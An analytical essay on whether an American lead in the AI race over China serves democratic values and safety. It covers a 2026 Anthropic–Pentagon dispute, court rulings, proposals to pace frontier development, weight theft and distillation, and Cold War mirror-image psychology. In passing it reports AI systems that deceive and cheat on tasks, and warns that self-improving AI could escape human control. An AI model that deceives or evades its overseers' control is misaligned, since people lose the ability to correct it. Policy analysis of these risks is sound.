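The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 and does not let other parties compete for power. It controls the courts, the army and the press, so people mistreated by the state have no independent institution to turn to. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, one of the few formal limits on a leader's time in office. According to Anthropic, security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not have managed. China has also exported such technology, which has helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

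Aschenbrenner and Anthropic fear a permanent dictatorship because AI could replace the people repression depends on. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff in 1989 and nearly twice as many informers, in a country of 16 million. AI that could read every message and watch every camera would make most of them unnecessary. Armed robots might also carry out orders that people would refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

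Amodei wrote in a January essay quoted by Axios, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He singled out China because it already runs a high-tech surveillance state and is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

Some supporters of an American lead worry more about the very long run, and fear that permanent Party rule would end moral progress. The abolition of slavery and votes for women began as minority causes, and won because people could campaign for them. A world without such campaigns might keep its worst mistakes forever. These supporters accept that life under the Party might be fairly comfortable. AI might plan an economy well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward, whose famine killed tens of millions, and a government that nobody could overthrow might worry less about what people say. But to someone who expects humanity to last for millions of years,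 the end of moral progress could still be an enormous loss.

The prediction that a dictatorship would relax its control is doubtful, since entrenched dictatorships rarely have. The argument is about a system of government, not Chinese culture, which Taiwan shows is compatible with democracy. It also assumes that a free country would stay free after building AI this powerful.

### The winner must control its AI

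A government's values matter only while its AI obeys it. If the government that wins the AI race has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, its values matter in the other 80% of cases. If the chance is 90%, they matter in only 10%, so even a large difference between Washington's values and Beijing's matters little.

Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but treating the same AI as an obedient instrument of the state when he writes about China. The passage Bauschard quotes allows for both possibilities. In it, Amodei writes that Chinese projects will run alignment risks, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily. These claims are consistent, but the more likely AI is to escape human control, the less likely China is to dominate democracies with it. Amodei also writes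 that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of the Hugging Face incident and similar, less severe ones at Anthropic.

The Party's determination to keep power counts against it under the values claim. It may count in its favour under the safety claim, because a government that tolerates no rival has a strong motive to stop an AI system it cannot command. But its officials also have reasons to hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, so leaders might learn of a problem too late to stop it.

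### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A good political system does not guarantee that a government will use AI well. The clearest test of this so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

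That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets by itself.

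The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He called the demand for "all lawful purposes" common sense. By his account, the dispute was over who should set the limits, not over any operation the Pentagon was planning.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that, according to Amodei, no American company had ever received. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

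Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic sued twice. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing beforehand, and broken the law it cited. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

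Lin also thought that what officials did after the ban made no sense if they really feared sabotage. Immediately after the ban, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". By August the government was discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish a critic in this way.

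Thayer (2026) defended the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agreed that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is partly a democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board.

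On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed, because Anthropic trains restrictions into it, these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over its use in an overseas military operation. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

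The two courts drew opposite conclusions from AI's unpredictability. Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its opacity was no reason to single out Anthropic. In California, the government's lawyers stressed one refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

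Because the cases concern different laws, the second ruling does not overturn the first, and the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's main argument, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted a rehearing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

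This gives the values claim some support. Anthropic publicly refused its government, sued it and won one of two cases. It is very hard to imagine a Chinese company doing that to the People's Liberation Army. But the government did try to punish Anthropic, and the limits the company was defending were weak from the start. Lin found that they were purely contractual and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The limit on surveillance protected only Americans, so it offers less reassurance to people elsewhere.

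### Government, company and model

The dispute involved three sets of values that can change independently, though arguments about "American AI" or "Chinese AI" often treat them as one. The government wanted to decide which lawful uses to make of Claude, and Anthropic wanted two exceptions. Claude also had values of its own in a limited sense, because Anthropic trains it on a written constitution that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

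Chinese law ties the three together more closely, and tests of Chinese models show the effect. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored itself heavily in Chinese but much less in English. The censorship may also be shallow. An audit of a DeepSeek model found that politically sensitive material often appeared in the model's written reasoning but not in its answer. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model to answer questions that the original avoided.

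American models aren't politically neutral either. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots from several countries, and most came out left of centre. Base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, showed no clear lean. Questionnaires are a crude measure because a chatbot's answers can change with the wording and may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. Still, the result suggests that American chatbots do not simply copy the politics of whoever governs the United States. In July 2025 Trump tried to change their politics by ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to avoid. It applies only to government purchases, so it is narrower than China's filing rules, which cover what the public can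 use.

A chatbot's answers to questions about Tiananmen Square are weak evidence of what a government would do with advanced AI. A user who asks such questions has good reason to prefer an American model, but a secret police force wouldn't use the public chatbot. It could train its own version or run an open-weight model without the original safeguards, and a model that sounds liberal could still help it sort intercepted messages.

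### Concentration of power in a democracy

Elected leaders also depend on people who can refuse them. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, civil servants can resign, and officials can tell a journalist what they have seen. If AI does their jobs, a president who wants to stay in office illegally needs fewer accomplices. Knowing when to disobey takes judgement, and in his statement on the Pentagon dispute, Amodei warned that autonomous weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day.

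Amodei's warnings extend beyond China. His January essay, which Lin quotes, called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and listed AI companies among the dangers, though he admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. The Decoder notes that Claude reaches classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. It concedes that this does not fundamentally conflict with Anthropic's two limits, but argues that Amodei's products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

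A model trained to refuse abusive orders might preserve some of the protection that human officials provide, but a government might not want one. In the D.C. Circuit case, the majority counted Claude's built-in restrictions as evidence of a security risk, and a commander does have reason to worry about software that might refuse orders in the middle of a battle. Refusals designed by a company also give power to unelected executives. A law that limited both the government and its suppliers would meet that objection better than a contract, because voters can replace legislators.

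The United States still differs from China, because an American who wanted to rule permanently would have to overcome elections, courts, state governments and a free press, while the Party already rules without these obstacles. But the values claim is about how each government would behave once it had advanced AI, not how it behaves now. If Katzke and Futerman are right that such AI would make a coup much easier, this difference would shrink as the technology became more powerful.

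### Would a Chinese lead mean Chinese domination?

Permanent dictatorship would be terrible for people in China, but an American victory in the AI race might not spare them from it. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* notes that Amodei himself considers "the Chinese people themselves" the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. A model some months behind the frontier can read citizens' messages and match their faces, so Beijing does not need the world's best AI to watch them. Chip controls might make this surveillance slower and more expensive, but the United States could prevent it only by denying China capable AI indefinitely or overthrowing its government, and few advocates of racing openly propose either.

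The values claim therefore supports racing only if being first would let Beijing do something to the rest of the world that it could not do from second place. Bauschard doubts that Amodei has shown this. He points out that one country could have the best model while the other had AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A better model also isn't enough to produce and deploy drones, because somebody still has to obtain the minerals, run the factories, train the units and move the equipment into position. He argues that a lead would matter only if it gave a country a specific advantage that lasts, works outside a benchmark and defeats the other side's countermeasures.

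Anthropic explains in more detail how a lead in AI could become power. It says that the Chinese military is already buying AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also says that a government could field a new capability within weeks. Frontier AI would also speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in one field could become a lead in many. China could put better drone software to use quickly because it already manufactures on a vast scale.

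Yet Anthropic also writes that the competition has no point at which one side has conclusively won. It adds that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more widely abroad. If so, a rival can erode the advantage of having the best model first. Domination is more plausible if AI improves in a sudden jump, but Katzke and Futerman think that is also when the winner is most likely to lose control of its AI.

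Beijing might not want to dominate other countries even if it had the means. China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, against Vietnam. It has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has hundreds of overseas bases and dozens of treaty allies. Sceptics conclude that the Communist Party wants security at home and has little interest in imposing its system on others.

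That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because until recently China lacked the power to do much more. In 1895 the United States had a small army and almost no overseas empire, but by the end of 1898 it had defeated Spain and was taking over the Philippines. Great power may make any country more aggressive, which is also a reason to worry about an American monopoly. China also claims Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The loss of Taiwan's freedom is the most concrete harm that a Chinese military lead might bring, and it would be grave, though far short of world domination.

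### What each view implies

The earlier example of a race allows a rough comparison of these positions. In it, racing raises America's chance of being first from 60% to 80%, adds 5 percentage points to each side's risk of catastrophe, and does not make China speed up. The table shows how bad Chinese control of working AI would have to be, compared with catastrophe, for racing to be worthwhile.

| Assumption | Chinese control must be at least this bad |
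|---|---|
| American control would do no harm | 18% as bad as catastrophe |
| American control would be 10% as bad as catastrophe | 26% |
| American control would be 30% as bad as catastrophe | 42% |
| American control would do no harm, but the risks of catastrophe start at 60% and 70% instead of 10% and 20% | 43% |
| The same, with risks that start at 85% and 95% | No figure is high enough |

Someone sure that a Chinese lead would mean a permanent world dictatorship would probably put the figure above most of these thresholds. Someone who expects the Party to repress its own people but not rule others should put it near zero, because most of that repression would happen even if China came second. For someone who fears a comfortable world without moral progress, the figure depends almost entirely on how much they care about the distant future.

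Most people are unsure which of these futures a Chinese lead would bring, and that uncertainty lowers the figure. Suppose someone thinks a permanent world dictatorship would be half as bad as catastrophe, and that a Chinese lead would have a one in five chance of producing it. That danger makes a Chinese victory 10% as bad as catastrophe, which is below every threshold in the table. If the chance were one in two, the figure would be 25%, which would justify the race only if American control would do almost no harm and the risk of losing control were low.

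## Would the country that is ahead use its lead for safety?

The safety argument for an American lead in AI depends on the leader slowing down when it matters. If American developers are nine months ahead of China and keep going at full speed, they reach each dangerous level of capability nine months sooner than China would, with no extra time to prepare for it. The lead must be long enough for useful safety work and secure enough that a rival can't close it through theft, and someone must be willing to give up part of it.

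### How much time a lead can buy

In Aschenbrenner's example, a country with a two-year lead stops for six months at a critical moment and is still 18 months ahead. It could slow down instead. Suppose America is nine months ahead and drops to half speed while China keeps its pace. China catches up after 18 months, during which American developers make nine months' worth of progress. They gain nine extra months, the same as if they had stopped for nine months.

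A country that slows down alone can gain no more time than the length of its lead before a rival catches up, however it spreads the delay. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. An American lead of nine months can't provide even one year, so China would have to slow down as well, by agreement or because it lacked chips.

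Aschenbrenner's plan also depended on a single project controlling the lead, so that it could decide when to stop. He expected the American government to create that project by taking over the most advanced work by 2027 or 2028. In December 2026 several competing companies do that work, and the gaps between them are much smaller than the country's lead over China.

### How far ahead is the United States?

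The lead looks smallest when people rate ordinary conversations by choosing between two anonymous answers. By this measure, Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026. The top models score around 1,500, so the gap is about 40 points, which means people would prefer the American model's answer only about 56% of the time. The gap may be wider on difficult work, because many everyday questions are too easy to separate two good models.

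Estimates in months measure how long after the first American models a Chinese model reached the same level. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, about eight months behind. In June David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the American lead was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote in November that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. All of these figures are well below Aschenbrenner's two years.

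The American lead looked even shorter in June, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Axios reported that it could match models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, and that prominent people in Silicon Valley praised it. But Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model. The company had already built Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release them.

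Comparisons of public models can mislead in either direction, because American developers have unreleased models and Chinese developers may have them too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans must have the best models just because they are American. Pukar Hamal, who runs an AI company, replied in effect that American companies have the most chips and data. Both could be right, since a secret Chinese breakthrough is possible, but a shortage of chips would make it harder for Chinese developers to train a much larger model or run thousands of copies of it.

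The lead is therefore most plausibly several months, perhaps close to a year. That is enough time to fix a known security problem or study a suspicious model, but it may not be enough to learn how to control a system far more capable than today's.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

A rival can close the gap by stealing a trained model's weights, which are stored in computer files. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. The theft would immediately eliminate the lead in that model, even if it had taken a year to build. The rival would still have to learn how to build the next one, though the stolen model might help.

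In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights and can use ordinary paid accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much their models improved as a result.

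Distillation has limits that stealing a model's weights doesn't. The copy is usually weaker than the original, especially on tasks the copy's developer didn't ask the original about, and nobody can distil a model they can't use. A company can therefore protect its best model from distillation by keeping it internal, but an employee or a hacker could still take the weights, and outside researchers couldn't study the model.

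Copying also weakens the case for racing. If Chinese developers make part of their progress by imitating American models, an American company that speeds up will speed them up too. When it slows down, they have less to copy, so a month's delay shortens its lead by less than a month. People who think Chinese developers mostly imitate American ones should therefore worry less about slowing down than people who think they would do just as well alone, though better security is useful in either case.

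### A plan to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 proposal to pace the frontier tested the argument in practice, because he wanted America to keep its lead while using some of the extra time for safety.

Amodei had two reasons. One was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The other was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, which engineers call recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

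He had not supported earlier calls for a pause because he thought researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous AI from the models of 2023, which could not carry out complicated plans or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do sometimes deceive and cheat, so researchers could study those behaviors during a delay.

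His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team the same kind of access as its employees. The team checks whether the company follows its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
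3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second is harder because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies, and Amodei said that some forms of coordination would need government support. But the second step would do the most to let developers use the national lead for safety. If every American developer slowed down by three months, none would lose ground to another, and together they would give up at most three months of their lead over China.

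In June, Anthropic had been more cautious about acting alone. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Quartz (2026), and its co-founder Jack Clark said the industry had a gas pedal but no brake. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that this was a real call for restraint and told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

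### Rivals agreed, but Washington refused

Altman and Musk both supported Amodei on the day he published the September essay. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", Altman wrote in a post, adding that OpenAI had been discussing the idea for weeks (Gupta, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*, 2026). According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he also said that safety concerns would delay the company's IPO until at least 2027 and that OpenAI officials had discussed pausing some tests.

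This support matters because the most obvious obstacle to an industry agreement is that a competitor will refuse, and three of the most important people in American AI had publicly accepted the principle. But posting support on social media is easy, and companies can discuss a pause without pausing.

The next day Trump said the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". He told reporters "We're leading China in AI" and said he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". He allowed that there could be guardrails, but CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that he thought the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

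Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also cited China in opposing a moratorium. He told CNN that China would overtake the United States if there were one, and that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate. He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. In an interview quoted in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026), he said that Congress should resist imposing an emergency moratorium and that "it's got to be done right".

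Johnson was mostly answering a proposal Amodei had not made. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and that it should preserve the American lead. A rule requiring a few more weeks of testing would slow developers much less than a moratorium. Johnson could still object that Congress might write a badly designed law, or that short delays might keep growing, but neither objection shows that any delay would lose the race.

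Trump and Johnson wanted to protect the lead, whereas Aschenbrenner had defended it partly because the United States could give some of it up to gain time for safety work. Trump and Johnson's position makes sense if the main purpose is to keep China from gaining power. It doesn't support the claim that an American lead would make AI safer, because a government that refuses to give up any of its lead gets no extra time from it.

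Sacks took a different line and told the companies to "go ahead". According to NPR, he said he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that they should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He added that caution was in their own interest, since they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. His point about permission is fair for a company acting alone, but competitors may well need the government's permission to slow down together.

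### What Anthropic did next

By the end of November, besides publishing an essay, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) for its next generation of models. It also planned to change how it would use future models. The White House had persuaded six companies to sign its voluntary accord, but the broader parts of Amodei's plan were still proposals.

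| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Work has begun |
| Later pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January |
| More staff for alignment and related work | Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before a model that advances the frontier helps to improve later ones | Promised as an experiment |
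| Shared limits for American companies | Proposed |
| A federal law on pacing | Outlined by Amodei |
| Coordination with China | An incident hotline |

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Protecting the weights could help preserve the American lead, since a six-week delay reduces that lead less than the theft of a model that took many months to develop.

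Moving staff to safety work may matter as much as the delay. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) says the employees previously worked on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, which cover several stages of building and running a model. A company that postpones training but leaves the same people improving its methods could make up much of the lost time later. Moving them makes that harder, at least while they stay in safety work.

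For 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei sees this wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement. Two weeks might be enough to discover that a model cheats on its tasks, but probably not to understand why or to fix it.

These measures came during a period of very fast progress. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year before. At that speed, a year that included six weeks with no work at all would still produce about 77% more progress than the year before. Anthropic has only delayed one stage of one model, and customers can still use its current models. Giansiracusa was therefore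 right that Anthropic intended to keep going fast, though wrong to expect no restraint at all.

Amodei's second essay also proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's use in improving itself, and pacing of the frontier. He wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. He thought companies had to take China into account, but argued that America's lead was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him about China and noted that Amodei also supported three bills to tighten controls on chips.

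If Congress adopted these proposals, rival American companies could slow down without relying on one another to do so voluntarily. The outline does not specify what pace would be too fast, though, and a law that only required companies to assess their own pace might change very little.

### How earlier promises fared

Anthropic has delayed or restricted models before. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI set one off anyway when it released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March, when ChatGPT was already famous. In April 2026 Anthropic released another model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software.

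Both were decisions about release. A company can keep a model from the public and still use it to build a better one, so holding back a release reduces misuse more than it slows the race. The delay in November 2026 went further because it postponed training.

Promises made in advance have a worse record. The best known was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. From the start, it had an exception for an emergency in which a bad actor such as a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe. The policy therefore already included the better-us-than-them argument, though only for an extreme case.

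Anthropic kept part of this promise in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But the same month, it narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the access and skill to steal a model. This is one of the most dangerous routes for theft, and excluding it made the promise easier to keep.

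Anthropic's current promise, which dates from February 2026 and is weaker than its earlier one, is to consider a delay mainly when it is leading the race and its leaders think there is a significant risk of catastrophe. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors sped ahead. He is partly right, since a company in fifth place gains the world very little time by stopping. But when several companies are close together, each can say that it isn't clearly in front, so none of them has to stop.

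OpenAI has promised to hold back too. Its 2018 charter said that if another project that cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had included Aschenbrenner, in May 2024. People familiar with the team's work told reporters that it had never received that share.

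That case is especially relevant to his argument because OpenAI was then well ahead of every Chinese developer, so it had the kind of lead that is supposed to make room for safety research. It also had a specific plan to use some of that lead for it. Its main commercial pressure came from Google, Anthropic and Meta, and from customers who wanted more of its existing products.

### Who should set the pace?

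Some critics think slowing down is a mistake. Leavy writes that there are two ways to win the AI race: creating the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. If every model needs an owner who can withdraw it when something goes wrong, American companies can't publish weights, and Chinese companies would then supply the developing world. Leavy points out that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

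Download counts show that Chinese open models are popular, which matters for business and influence, but they are weak evidence of who will first build an AI system that could escape control. Leavy's other point is more serious. If China doesn't slow down and doesn't depend on copying, every month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. On almost any estimate of the lead, the US would still be ahead after the six-week delay, but it might not be after the year or two of delay that Amodei hopes for.

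Karpf objects to who would be in charge. He thinks Amodei is probably sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of caution, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also argues that the plan favours Anthropic, because the government would require competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows.

Karpf argues that embedded evaluators would lack the legal backing that bank supervisors have. The law requires banks to admit supervisors, and the government can punish banks that misbehave. Evaluators whom a company has invited have no such law or threat of punishment behind them. He also asks who would pay them. If they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they depend on the company's investors for high salaries, they won't be independent. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen,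 the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

In November, Amodei proposed that Congress make evaluators compulsory, which partly meets this objection. His proposals alone don't settle who pays the evaluators or whether evaluators can later work for the company. But even an evaluator with limited independence could tell the public whether Anthropic delayed its training, which outsiders now have to take on trust.

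Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite criticism, that Anthropic isn't being careful enough. He argues that its "race to the top" may spread good practices, but its progress also pushes other companies to build more powerful AI. Because he believes even the best safety practices are still inadequate, he thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, so Anthropic doesn't need to stay ahead to influence safety.

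### Does rivalry at home use up the lead?

Events in autumn 2026 give some support to the idea that a lead makes slowing down possible. Anthropic, one of the leading companies, delayed its next model and moved people to safety work, even though Trump had opposed a slowdown. A struggling company might not have taken that risk. Karpf noted that Anthropic had recently made a profit for two quarters in a row and was outcompeting OpenAI.

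But the same events show that a single company can use little of the national lead. In the November essay, as Lotz quotes it, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead over China, the same share that Aschenbrenner's country gives up when it stops for six months out of twenty-four. But six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company. A company with that lead over its nearest American rival would usually be limited by that rival long before it was limited by China.

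The second reading fits the longer record better. Companies have chosen to hold back in particular cases, but they have repeatedly weakened promises that would have forced them to do so while competitors continued. They may still hold back without being forced to. Anthropic had already given itself permission to keep going when it decided on the November delay, so it made a real sacrifice that its own rules did not require.

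A longer American lead over China would not solve this problem. If America were two years ahead but its three best companies were still two months apart, each would face almost the same pressure to hurry as it does now. Slowing them all down together would require a law, or at least the government's permission for the companies to make an agreement. A joint slowdown is the main way to turn a lead over China into time for safety work, but Sacks left the decision about slowing down to individual companies, and Trump and Johnson cited the race with China as a reason not to slow down.

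## How reliable have such judgments about one's own side been?

Trump and Johnson refused to slow down because they were sure which country ought to be ahead. People on both sides of earlier rivalries were just as sure. Psychologists studied this confidence during the Cold War. Since then, several governments and companies have acted on similar beliefs, which investigators could later check.

### The same picture on both sides

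In 1960 Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Russian-born psychologist at Cornell University, travelled around the Soviet Union and talked in Russian with people he met. He reported the next year, in *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations*, that they described America much as Americans described the Soviet Union. People in each country believed five things about the other:

- It was the aggressor.
- Its government exploited and deceived its own people.
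- Most of its people did not really support the government.
- Nobody could trust it to keep its word.
- Its policies verged on madness.

Bronfenbrenner had no random sample or questionnaire, and Soviet citizens had reasons to be careful about what they told a visiting American. His report shows that the two pictures matched, but not how many people held them.

Stuart Oskamp, another American psychologist, tested the idea in a study published in 1965. He asked American students how much they approved of things that both countries had done, and they rated the same act more favourably when the United States had done it. In *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, Oskamp and Hartry (1968) gave 320 first-year students 50 pairs of matching acts and looked at which answers tended to go together. Warlike acts formed a similar group for both countries, so the students could recognise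 hostility on either side, but the smaller groups had little in common.

A generation later, Eagles and Tobin (1992), in *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions*, updated Oskamp's questions and gave them to American and French-Canadian students. Both groups judged American and Soviet actions by a double standard. The Canadians were not judging their own country, so patriotism can't be the whole explanation.

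A double standard isn't always a mistake. A missile base may be more dangerous under a dictatorship than under a democracy, and a student who thinks so has a reason to rate the two differently. Baroch (1982), in *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, thought Americans had more often made the opposite error of assuming that Soviet leaders were like themselves. He called the expected convergence of the two systems a myth and détente an illusion. Oskamp's method can't settle whether a double standard is justified, because it measures only whether people judge the two countries differently.

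Driving is a cleaner test, because at most half of any group can be safer than its median driver. When the psychologist Ola Svenson asked students to compare themselves with the others in their group, 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes said they were safer than the median. At most 50 of every 88 Americans who said so could have been right, so knowing that an American student had made this claim would raise the chance that it was true from 50% to no more than 57%.

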